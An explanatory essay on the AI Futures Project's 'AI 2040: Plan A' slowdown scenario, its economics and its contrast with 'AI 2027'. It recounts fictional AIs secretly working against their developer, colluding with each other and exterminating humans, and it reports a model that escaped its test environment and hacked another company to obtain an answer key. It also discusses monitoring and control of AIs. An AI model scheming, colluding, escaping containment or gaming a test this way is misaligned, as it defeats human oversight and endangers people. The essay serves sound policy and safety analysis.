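# AI 2040: Plan A and the argument that slowing AI protects prosperity

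## Background: the AI Futures Project and its two scenarios

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a policy proposal written as a story. The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, published it on 9 July 2026. The story runs year by year from 2027. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that machines smarter than any human arrive in 2040 instead of around 2030.

People who want to slow AI usually say that it is dangerous, and the six authors think it could kill everyone. But they also expect the slower world they describe to grow rich faster than any economy ever has. They and some of their readers therefore present a slowdown as the way to get AI's benefits, which opponents think it would sacrifice.

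### Superintelligence, compute and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, described it on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (2026) as AI that beats the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. He does not think anyone has built it yet. He thought Claude Fable, a leading model from Anthropic, might beat the best people at some kinds of task but definitely not at all of them. Top-expert-level AI, a step below superintelligence, is as good as the best human experts in every profession but not far beyond them.

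Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Training produces a new model. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Plan A restricts training far more than inference.

An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress that begins once AI systems do the research that improves AI, because better systems speed up the research and so lead to still better systems sooner. Nobody knows how fast this would go, but the AI Futures Project has estimated the pace, and Ryuta Hamamoto of the Japanese consulting firm TIMEWELL reports its figures in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). If nobody slows down, AI that can automate coding arrives in early 2030, and research on AI software then runs at 5 times its present speed. This rises to 25 times by the middle of that year. By the end of the year, AI at the level of top experts has raised it to 250 times,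 and a still stronger AI researcher has raised it to 2,000 times. Superintelligence follows in early 2031, with research running at 10,000 times its present speed.

More compute would speed all this up. Kokotajlo guessed on the Lawfare podcast that ten times the compute would make research about three times faster and a hundred times the compute would make it ten times faster, so speed would grow with roughly the square root of compute. Much of Plan A's design follows from these guesses, though the process they describe has barely begun.

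### The group and its first scenario

Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published a scenario for the years through 2026. He got many things wrong but correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in writing before they answer. His group now gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, according to Hamamoto.

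The group became famous with *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 and written by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; Lifland led the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting contest at RAND, a research institute; Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the others' material in a livelier style. The five drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than a hundred people.

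*AI 2027* was a forecast. It states that its goal was "predictive accuracy" and that it makes no recommendations. In its scenario, companies automate AI research in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The AI Futures Project now summarizes the consequences as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios noted in *First look* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

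### Plan A and the people behind it

Six people signed the second scenario: Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, in that order. Greenblatt is also chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Press coverage tends to name Kokotajlo first, but according to the project's own credits, which Hamamoto cites, Larsen started Plan A and had the final say on its content. Kokotajlo supplied many of the core ideas and wrote a large share of the main text.

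Alexander is not on the list, though the scenario includes some of his writing. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explained on publication day that he had contributed less than he did to *AI 2027*, and that staying off the list left him freer to discuss the plan in his own way. His essay makes the argument from abundance more bluntly than the scenario does, so it should be read as the view of a contributor, without the group's endorsement.

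In the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, the later date is the result of deliberate government action, without which superintelligence would have come in 2030. The group's default timeline has therefore moved by about three years since *AI 2027*, not the thirteen that the titles might suggest. Even that shift is partly a choice of presentation, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group wanted its scenarios to cover different possible years. 2030 was Larsen's median estimate. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, with even odds that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028.

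The group wrote its policy proposal as a story because its members think most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable once somebody tries to write down in detail how they would succeed. Writing out the details reveals awkward steps and side effects. The group calls this method scenario scrutiny and decided to apply it to its own proposal first.

### The timeline, from 2029 to 2040

In the scenario, current trends intensify over the next two years. AI agents take on more work, Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI is the leading issue by the 2028 election. The data centres under construction at that point cost twice the American military budget.

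In 2029 the US president, whom the scenario does not name, proposes a deal to China. China accepts because its leaders share some of Washington's fears about losing control of AI, and because they are behind and an enforced deal would stop either country from pulling ahead. Both countries declare their compute, admit each other's inspectors and stop training new models for about six months while engineers fit data centres with monitoring equipment. Existing models remain available to customers. By the end of the year most other countries have joined.

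Kokotajlo now regrets this order of events. He told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match its rules. He now finds this approach both more plausible and strategically better. In August the group published tentative proposals for domestic rules, and on 30 September he testified before a Senate subcommittee.

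Training resumes in 2030 under limits. Over the next five years, the governments jointly raise the ceiling on AI capability until AI reaches top-expert level in about 2035, and then they stop again.

The case for prosperity depends largely on that stopping point. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI at this level is weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary techniques and strong enough to transform the economy. By control he means keeping the AIs in secure data centres, under constant watch by people and other AIs, so that they can do no great harm even if their aims are bad. He does not expect such measures to contain a superintelligence, so the scenario uses the pause to work on alignment, the problem of building AI whose goals are the ones people meant it to have. Vast numbers of expert-level AIs do much of this research. AIs also do most of the world's paid work, and the economy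 grows at unprecedented rates. A citizen's dividend, a regular payment to every citizen funded by permit fees for compute and robots, replaces lost wages.

In 2040 regulators are satisfied that the AIs are aligned. People hand over more and more institutions to them, past the point where anyone could shut the AIs down, and AI development begins to move carefully toward superintelligence.

The move to superintelligence could come later than 2040, however. Alexander writes that it follows quickly after the handover in the scenario "for narrative flow", and that if the AIs ask for until 2100 to be sure, people should agree. A much longer wait would postpone whatever only superintelligence can provide, but the economic gains in the scenario begin well before the pause ends.

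### The four principles

Kokotajlo summarizes the deal in four principles, and one of them, buying time, is why the plan is known as a slowdown. The governments forbid intelligence explosions so that AI improves each year at roughly its historical pace and researchers have about a decade to learn how to make it safe.

Under total research transparency, companies publish nearly everything about how they develop AI, including the designs, the training methods and the activity in their research data centres. Customers' conversations stay private. The weights, which are the numbers that make up a finished model, also stay private because anyone who had them could run the model without its safeguards. The authors want outsiders to be able to spot dangerous experiments and hidden loyalties, such as a chatbot that quietly favours its owner's preferred candidate.

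Broad diffusion largely follows from these two. If the leaders cannot pull ahead and everyone can read their research, dozens of companies in many countries will catch up, and no single firm or government will hold all the most capable AI. AI 2040: Plan A presents this as its main answer to the fear of AI-assisted dictatorship. Diffusion also affects the economics, because many companies selling similar AI would have to compete on price.

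Reversible progress deals with a danger that the rest of the plan creates. Countries keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute and, on Kokotajlo's guess, run three to ten times faster. Plan A would therefore make all new data centres easy to destroy. Each would have a kill switch that the rival power can use, or would stand in a country where the rival could easily seize it, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

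A handful of factories make the world's AI chips, and nearly all of those chips sit in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, so inspectors can count them and no country has to rely on trust. In the scenario, each side ends 2029 confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Each country polices its own companies in full view of the others, without a world regulator.

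### What is recommendation and what is prediction

On the scenario's front page, the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends carrying out the plan and predicts the effects that follow in the story. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his rule of thumb is to treat everything except the handful of key policies as a forecast. Alexander says that America is wise because the story requires it, while every other country behaves as it really would.

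The line between recommendation and forecast is sometimes unclear. For example, *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a citizen's dividend with some share for foreigners, but the much smaller sum that foreigners get in the story is the authors' guess at what American politics would allow. Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that many readers struggled to tell hopes from forecasts, and Kokotajlo concedes that the group could have been clearer. Still, under the rule, the enormous growth figures are conditional forecasts, so an economist who finds them incredible is disputing a claim that the authors make.

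The group also tests its ideas in tabletop exercises and has run about a hundred. Only ten or so began from Plan A. Those went better on average than the rest, though in roughly two of them a new administration dropped the restraints and misaligned AIs took over. Players in these ten assumed from the start that the United States and China had already agreed in principle, so the results offer slight evidence about what a deal would lead to and none about whether there will be one.

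### The other plans and the authors' odds

At the 2029 fork, the president in the scenario has several other options. The table lists each one with how likely five of the authors think it is to actually happen. These estimates come from a supplement by Lifland, which Hamamoto summarises.

| Plan | What happens | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| D, "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence) | Companies race to superintelligence at nearly full speed; this is the default | 25–50% |
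| C, "Burn the Lead" | The leading company spends a little of its lead on safety | 10–20% |
| C+, a variant of C | Domestic regulation buys somewhat more time | 8–25% |
| B, "Fight China" | The US sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra time for safety | 8–15% |
| A, "Verified Slowdown" | The US and China make the deal described above | 3–15% |
| S, "Shut it all down" | Countries agree to stop developing more capable AI | No separate figure |

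Plan S is the only alternative the authors have much sympathy for, but they object that it would not last. In a passage that the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, they say that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race, and that researchers would have made less progress on safety with AI frozen in the meantime. Alexander points to arms control, where the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades but expired in 2026. Anyone who thinks a US–China agreement could hold for a generation has good reason to prefer Plan S. Kokotajlo says he might switch to it himself if it proved more feasible and stable than Plan A.

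80,000 Hours reports the authors' odds of Plan A "or something like it" as 5–20%, a little above the range in the table. The looser wording probably explains part of the gap. Opinions have also changed since July, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo afterwards raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his odds of Plan D from 30% to 20%. All these figures are personal judgements, not calculated from a model, and they all imply that the scenario's rich and careful world probably will not come about.

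## What the authors said in July 2026, and how it differs from AI 2027

On 10 July 2026, the day after *AI 2040: Plan A* came out, the news site Semafor published a short opinion piece by one of its journalists, who had spoken to Kokotajlo. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told him. De-growthers think economies should stop growing or shrink, though people in this debate use the word loosely for anyone who opposes technological progress. Kokotajlo added that anyone who wants to benefit from "that growth and abundance" has to avoid the risks that come with it.

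Kokotajlo assumes that AI can bring great wealth, and he thinks people will enjoy it only if they get past the dangers. He does not say that slowing AI would make anyone richer, or richer sooner. An accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, could agree with everything he said and still think the risks are small.

The journalist went further than anything he quotes from Kokotajlo, concluding that safety and rapid growth "can be the same thing". He found the plan "far from anti-AI propaganda" and thought it allowed more than enough AI progress for unprecedented growth. He also argued that even if frontier development stopped immediately, existing models would set off years of innovation once companies had built enough data centres to run them. He found the plan's politics less convincing, and said they reminded him of a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly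 set aside greed and self-interest.

He also noted that the AI safety movement had so far relied on fear, citing *AI 2027*, and wondered whether optimism about AI and prosperity "might be a better sales pitch" for a slowdown. Kokotajlo replied that the group had aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion. He expected the group's "clumsy framing" to annoy many readers, and he hoped that "more savvy people" would take inspiration from its work and come up with something compelling.

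His answer understates how much thought the group gave to its readers. He told Lawfare in August that the group writes so much about the race with China in its scenarios because people in Washington already think in those terms, and it wants to "meet them where they are". In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander mentions a warning not to call the citizen's dividend a universal basic income, and says the group kept its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text in case they put policymakers off. These decisions about persuasion were meant to avoid alarming officials, and none of them promotes the plan as a route to wealth.

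### How long the pause lasts

Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. In the scenario, AI development stops completely twice, for about six months in 2029 and for roughly five years from about 2035, with a long period of controlled progress in between. Semafor wrongly reported that Plan A pauses development for "a couple of years".

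Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarized Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, write that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely past those five years if nobody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo described the plan to Lawfare's listeners as a "graduated controlled scale-up" over the 2030s, with pauses at key points, rather than a freeze until 2040 followed by a sprint.

Semafor therefore understated the length of the delay and overstated how much the pause would stop. Benefits that only a superintelligence could provide would arrive at least ten years later than in a race that went well. Other benefits would hardly be delayed, since existing models stay on sale during the six-month stop and better ones keep coming out until the mid-2030s. How much people lose from the delay depends on which benefits require a superintelligence.

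### What the authors told other interviewers

Most of what the authors said that summer was about danger. Axios reported the plan first, on 9 July, and called it a "new warning" in its headline. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. Larsen described a "really scary status quo" and said the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Neither mentions growth or abundance in the remarks Axios printed, although the reporter may have left that part out.

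Kokotajlo also told Axios that it is good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". This fits his reply to Semafor, because a group hoping to win people over with a promise of riches would be unlikely to begin by predicting that they would ignore it.

He did talk about wealth in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 27 and 28 July, mainly because Luisa Rodriguez asked him what living through 2036 and 2037 would be like. In the extracts that Rodriguez and Cox give, he says that life by then is "pretty great for people materially". AIs and robots would make everything so cheaply that people would feel incredibly wealthy compared with a decade earlier, and anyone who wanted a nice home could have one in a building that robots put up. He was much less sure about everything else. He expected today's political factions to disappear and new ones to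 form around questions that nobody argues about now, and he compared the upheaval to the way the Industrial Revolution changed people's religions as well as their incomes. Social change would be slower than the AIs, because people would still think at their usual speed, but it would feel very fast to them. Rodriguez and Cox call the period "bewildering, materially abundant, and socially chaotic all at once".

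In the Lawfare interview on 3 August, the host, legal scholar Kevin Frazier, asked Kokotajlo, as an accelerationist would, why anyone should delay superintelligence if it could solve every problem and AI was already solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Kokotajlo said that he does want people to build superintelligence eventually, and then explained how a race to it would go wrong. He did not argue that Plan A brings most of the benefits anyway.

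Suppose Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of building the next Claude, which then built its own successor, and so on at increasing speed. The company could trust the final superintelligence only if every model in the chain had passed on the right goals, and Kokotajlo thinks today's models don't have the right goals. He thinks people would most likely lose control. He told Lawfare that others put the chance at only 10%, but that even 10% was "pretty scary". If a company did keep control, its chief executive would command an army of superintelligences, and rival countries might go to war to prevent that.

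Kokotajlo gave Frazier a list of the problems that Plan A tries to solve, in order of priority: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. Slow growth is not on the list, and he discussed growth only at the end, when Frazier asked for final thoughts. He said that the world would change dramatically in the 2030s under Plan A, and that governments would want to limit their economies to something like one doubling a year, compared with growth of 3% or 4% today. Even with AI held at human level, he said, there would be "abundance for everyone". He seemed to mention this because listeners might otherwise miss it, not as the main reason to adopt the plan.

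### Alexander's argument from surplus

Alexander makes the argument that Kokotajlo left out. In *Introducing Plan A* he writes that he spent a year or two close to despair over a dilemma. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably end in oligarchy or extinction, so people should try to hold AI back. But holding back technology, which he calls degrowth, has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. He says that small doses cause needless poverty and death, and that large doses break "the engine of social advance", so that whole civilisations fall into pessimism and paranoia that they can hardly escape.

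He does not think technology's good record rules out worrying about a particular technology. But everyone who wants to stop one believes their case is the justified exception, so a rule against blocking technology without good reason stops nobody.

Plan A offers Alexander a way out because the gains are so large. If powerful AI is as close and as transformative as the group believes, he argues, there is "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". Addressing two prominent technology enthusiasts, the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, he says that even Plan A's slower path would bring much faster progress than he thinks they have in mind. If Cowen wants the economy to grow by more than 10% a year in the 2030s, Plan A will give him more than 100%. If Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, he can have it by 2035.

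Plan A is much faster than ordinary technological progress, because it includes AI that can do nearly any expert's job by 2035, but it is slower than a race to superintelligence that goes well. Alexander argues that the race would not go well, and he describes the choice as one between cancer cures in 2035 and "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033". His argument will therefore persuade only people who already believe, as the group does, that AI will soon be extremely powerful and that racing ahead with it would be a disaster. Someone who expects powerful AI but not the disaster will see Plan A as delaying wealth that was coming anyway. Someone who expects neither has no reason to care about the plan. Alexander admits this, saying he is wrong about everything if the 2040s bring only "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations".

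The group accepts that its plan gives up some growth for safety. In a footnote from the scenario, quoted by a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the authors estimate that the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s and would grow more without the "severe limits" on AI progress and robot production. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes these limits. Governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors can watch it, and allow the production of robots and compute to grow "only" fourfold a year. The authors expect so much wealth that they think people can easily afford to give some up.

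### Who owns the prosperity framing

Near the end of his essay, which the group has not endorsed, Alexander calls his side "the good cop", then says he should not have said "we". He writes that "nobody else on the team seemed that interested" in satisfying accelerationists, and that the others were trying to work out what would give people the best chance of staying alive.

They also asked him to make clear that the pace in the scenario is provisional. They will recommend going slower or faster if the evidence in the 2030s favours it. This ought to matter to anyone persuaded by the argument from surplus. An accelerationist might support Plan A for the sake of cancer cures in 2035, but the authors haven't promised to keep to that date.

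Alexander says it is a coincidence that the safest pace also produces so much wealth, and jokingly credits divine benevolence. But much of the wealth is a by-product of how the authors hope to solve alignment. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade by themselves, but thinks it might take a few years with the help of a billion trustworthy AIs that do research as well as people and think a hundred times faster. The plan therefore needs highly capable AI for safety, and AIs that can do alignment research can do most other jobs too. The wealth also helps hold the deal together, since in Alexander's account countries other than the United States and China accept the rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the money.

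The prosperity framing comes from several people. The six authors forecast the growth and are responsible for the figures. Kokotajlo argues that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy that growth. Alexander turned the forecast into an argument that accelerationists should welcome a slowdown, and the Semafor journalist thought of using it as a pitch.

### A forecast and a plan

*AI 2040* is the AI Futures Project's own answer to a challenge it had set for others fifteen months earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to argue with *AI 2027* and announced prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They particularly wanted to hear from optimists. In a note after the second ending, they said that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like that ending, and asked the companies to sketch in about ten pages what success would look like.

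In 2025, the introduction to AI 2027 compared predicting how superhuman AI would go to predicting how a third world war would go. In the 2026 introduction to AI 2040: Plan A, the authors compared their task to predicting how best to fight such a war.

*AI 2027* opens more neutrally than its reputation suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues first predict that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, but do not yet say whether it will be good or bad. In the PDF edition's foreword, which is a little darker, they warn that society is "nowhere near prepared".

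*AI 2040* opens more grimly than *AI 2027*, although it is supposed to be the hopeful one. The AI Futures Project first recalls its prediction that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, then introduces Plan A as a "positive vision". The authors later write that the industry "has no remotely adequate plan" for controlling superintelligence and that this "could easily get us all killed". They are also more direct about whom they blame. *AI 2027* features a fictional company, OpenBrain, because the authors did not want to single out a real one. In the introduction to *AI 2040*, they write that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind probably understand the danger and are going ahead anyway, perhaps because each thinks a rival would be worse.

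This page contains little about money. The authors promise "a flourishing future" without describing it in economic terms, and their short list of what happens in the scenario covers only the delay, public research, more companies at the frontier and mutually assured compute destruction. The subtitle of their announcement, "The least bad plan we currently know of", is more modest still.

### The two endings of AI 2027

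*AI 2027* splits into two endings in late 2027, when OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that does its research better than any human and secretly works against the company. The authors first wrote an ending in which OpenBrain races on. They then added one in which it slows down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. Politicians and officers come to depend on Agent-5 because it gives them better advice than anyone else can, so it gains influence without needing strange powers of persuasion. The AI Futures Project describes the 2027 holiday season as a time of "incredible optimism", with a booming economy and friendlier politics, and says this was probably the last month in which people could still have taken charge of their future.

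By 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people without real work live on a luxurious basic income. The United States and China end their arms race by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. It actually serves a deal the two countries' AIs made with each other. By 2030 it needs the land where people live for its factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, activates the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

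In the introduction, the authors quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the "glorious future" his company is aiming for. They repeat the phrase in the last sentence of this ending, where they write that Earth-born civilisation has a glorious future ahead of it, "but not with us".

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to an AI that reasons in plain English, so that researchers can follow its thinking and catch it if it schemes. The company then builds more capable models step by step, and these have the goals that people intended. Robots and fusion power become common, flying cars exist, and basic income and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries.

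Inequality still grows enormously. People who own the right AI investments become far richer than everyone else, and some billionaires become trillionaires. An Oversight Committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the president, controls the AIs and has more power than even the richest of them. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but the authors think a small group with so much power will before long either give it up or use it to end democracy. Its members might hand control to Congress, perhaps after some of them expose a plot by the others, or they might equally keep it for good.

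The authors call both outcomes plausible. Their current summary of *AI 2027* as a choice between extinction and irreversible concentration of power is therefore a little harsher than the story, which leaves open whether ordinary people get their power back. Even so, the AI Futures Project never recommended this ending. It warned that the technical side was optimistic and that the ending did "not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for".

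| | *AI 2027*: race | *AI 2027*: slowdown | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2040 |
| US–China deal | 2029, a sham arranged by the AIs | July 2028, worked out by superintelligences | 2029, made by governments before superintelligence exists |
| Main source of wealth | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Top-expert-level AI |
| Outcome for people | Extinction in 2030 | Survival and wealth, with a small committee in control of the AIs | Survival and wealth, with AI spread across many companies and countries |

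OpenBrain's caution in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 delays superintelligence by only four months, while Plan A delays it by ten years.

### Where the wealth comes from

Both endings of *AI 2027* include almost the same paragraph about the economic boom. People lose their jobs, but the AIs in government handle the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". The economy grows extremely fast, tax revenue keeps pace, and politicians become unusually generous to those who have lost out. The AI Futures Project uses this description for mid-2028 in the race ending, where the AI is Agent-5, and for October 2028 in the slowdown ending, where the AI is the well-behaved Safer-4. Safer-4 is helping people and Agent-5 is part of a scheme that will kill them, but nobody could tell this from the state of the economy.

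*AI 2027* therefore already contained abundance, with a similar rate of growth. The authors put the present doubling time of the world economy at about twenty years, or growth of about 3.5% a year. In their story, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, within a few years. This works out at about one doubling a year, close to the limit that Kokotajlo expects governments to set under Plan A. But nobody sets a limit in *AI 2027*, and the authors thought that a robot economy might eventually double in weeks.

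*AI 2040* changes when the wealth arrives and what produces it. In *AI 2027* it comes mostly from superintelligence, so people get rich at about the time they lose the ability to correct a mistake. In *AI 2040* the boom comes from AI at or below top-expert level, which the authors think people can still control. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo said it would be far better for the world if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, whereas at present they are starting with their own.

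Special economic zones speed up growth in *AI 2027* but serve to keep it within limits in *AI 2040*. In *AI 2027*, both governments waive red tape in the zones because each wants to build robots faster than the other. In *AI 2040*, according to the passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the zones keep AI-run industry where foreign inspectors can monitor it.

*AI 2027* had also raised the idea of a verified deal with China. In its slowdown ending, diplomats consider one in December 2027 and have several ways to enforce it. Inspectors could check that chips are switched off, or tamper-proof hardware could report what the chips are doing. OpenBrain's AIs are confident that a strict version would work if each side let the other help design it. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, so they do nothing. The AI Futures Project believed in 2025 that such a deal was technically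 possible but that politicians would probably not make it in time. Its low odds for Plan A suggest that it still believes this. The governments in *AI 2040* behave better because the authors are now recommending what governments should do.

In the slowdown ending, a few people also control the AIs, whereas at the end of *AI 2040* the aligned AIs act as a check on people. Alexander divides government into two layers in *Introducing Plan A*. Elected or ruling politicians keep the policy layer, which covers everyday decisions. The AIs take over the sovereignty layer, so if a president attempted a coup or tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Readers may well find this more alarming than an oversight committee, because it protects people from a dictator only if the AIs are aligned, and by that stage nobody can shut them down.

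### What the group wants from its readers

*AI 2027* invited readers to say where it was wrong. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wants readers to stop settling for the lesser evil and advocate for something good, and says that "if enough people do likewise, it can happen". The group would like governments to adopt something like Plan A soon because it does not know how much time is left.

Alexander recalls that Kokotajlo described the plan to him as a floor. When a politician calls for a ban on data centres, or for weaker safety rules so that America can beat China, voters should ask whether the proposal would eventually lead to an outcome at least as good as Plan A's. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo also suggests more immediate work. Hardware engineers could build devices that let countries verify a deal, and people in government could push for smaller measures, such as a rule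 that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research.

He also wants officials to attack the plan in war games, which suggests that the group is not mainly trying to sell a happy vision. He told Lawfare that when Japanese commanders rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942, the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the real Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and won in much the same way.

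### The view of the danger

Between 2025 and 2026 the group adopted a goal and a plan for reaching it, but its view of the danger hardly changed. Kokotajlo still thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. If governments did everything he recommends, he would still put the chance of total catastrophe at around 15%, which Rodriguez and Cox report he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. When Rodriguez asked whether people would solve alignment given enough time, he said they probably would if they carried out Plan A really well, but that, all things considered, he does not expect them to solve these problems in time. Kokotajlo has mostly not promoted the plan as a way to become rich, which would be hard to do while expressing these views.

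## Whether the gains are worth waiting for

Kokotajlo and his co-authors want to delay superintelligence so that the disruption it causes does not outweigh the benefits, as Lawfare put it when introducing an interview with him. Their argument depends on three premises: that people can enjoy what AI offers only if they survive and keep control of their future, that a race to superintelligence puts both at high risk, and that a delay lowers that risk enough to outweigh what people lose by waiting.

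The dead gain nothing from prosperity, but it is less clear that people without control gain nothing. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee controls the AIs and ordinary people are rich anyway. Somebody who cares only about material comfort might call that a success, but the AI Futures Project would not. Its *Plan A* warns that even if a company aligned its AIs, a tiny group or possibly one person would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and could use it to take over the world.

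"AI 2040: Plan A" argues that a race would go badly because of competition. It predicts that the leading company would probably not have much of a lead or slow down on its own for the sake of safety, and that people would probably not keep effective control as the AIs became superintelligent. Kokotajlo, who thinks loss of control is more likely than not, discussed the Hugging Face hack with 80,000 Hours as an early example. The OpenAI model that broke into the company was apparently looking for the answer key to a very hard hacking test, and its goal was probably just a high score. Kokotajlo expects companies to give later AIs longer-term goals, such as annual profits or victory in a war, and expects the failures to become more ambitious too.

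The hack is good evidence that a model will break rules to reach a goal and that a leading company can fail to contain it. It is much weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's judgement that a race would probably end in catastrophe.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 if it arrives on the schedule of a race, and nothing if a catastrophe comes first. Let p_race be the chance of catastrophe in a race and p_delay the chance if governments delay. T is the number of years they wait, and d is the share of their value that the gains lose with each year of waiting. Delay is the better choice if

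(1 − p_delay) × e^(−dT) > 1 − p_race

The left side is the chance of getting through the delay safely, discounted because the gains arrive late, and the right side is the chance of getting through a race safely. The formula leaves out anything people gain during the wait, and including the growth of the 2030s would make Plan A look better.

Most of the disagreement about d concerns how much less a benefit matters because it comes later. In climate economics, Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government put this at 0.1% a year, and William Nordhaus put it at 1.5%. Anyone who also worries that people will die before the gains arrive, or that some other disaster will strike first, has reason to use a higher figure.

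Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at something like 15%. The AI Futures Project's plan moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a delay of ten years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, gains that arrive ten years late keep about 90% of their value. Allowing for the 15% risk, the expected value of delay is 0.85 × 0.905, or about 77% of the value of getting the gains on time with no risk. Delay is therefore better than racing only if racing carries more than about a 23% risk of catastrophe. At a discount rate of 3%, the gains keep only 74% of their value and that threshold rises to about 37%.

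Kokotajlo said that people's estimates of the risk under Plan A differ, so the table also shows a lower and a higher one. Each cell gives the level of risk above which a race is worse than a ten-year delay.

| Value lost per year of delay (d) | 5% risk under delay | 15% risk under delay | 30% risk under delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 1% | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 3% | 30% | 37% | 48% |
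| 5% | 42% | 48% | 58% |

Kokotajlo's own numbers clearly favor waiting. If a race is more likely than not to end in catastrophe, a ten-year delay with a 15% risk is better than racing for any discount rate d below about 5.3%, and a rate that high is very impatient. His full risk estimate for a race should be higher still, because he also fears a world war and a dictatorship, which his figure for loss of control doesn't include.

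But the 15% applies only if governments carry out Plan A, and they might start it and then abandon it. Kokotajlo thinks a collapsed deal would leave the world no worse off than without one, because the rivals would destroy the compute built since the deal and researchers would have learned a lot in the meantime. Luisa Rodriguez put to him the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that neither side might be willing to destroy the data centres, because each economy would by then depend so heavily on its own. The race would then restart with far more compute than it has today. Kokotajlo agreed that governments might be "too chicken" if the danger looked modest, but he still thinks several slower years to study the problem would leave them better off. I find this the weakest part of the estimate, because regulators who underestimate the danger would be least willing to destroy the compute when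 it mattered most.

### A reader who puts the risk at 10%

In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo said that others put the risk from a race at only 10%, which he still called pretty scary. For a reader who accepts that figure and his 15% for Plan A, the race is safer, and delay is the worse choice even if the wait itself does no harm.

A reader that optimistic about a race would probably be more optimistic about Plan A too. Suppose they think it removes 70% of the danger, the same proportion as a fall from 50% to 15%. Their risk is then 10% under a race and 3% under delay. At a d of 1%, the wait is justified only if a race carries more than about 12% risk, so racing still wins narrowly. Delay wins if d is below about 0.75%. Even if Plan A removed the danger completely, this reader should accept a ten-year wait only if d is below about 1.05%.

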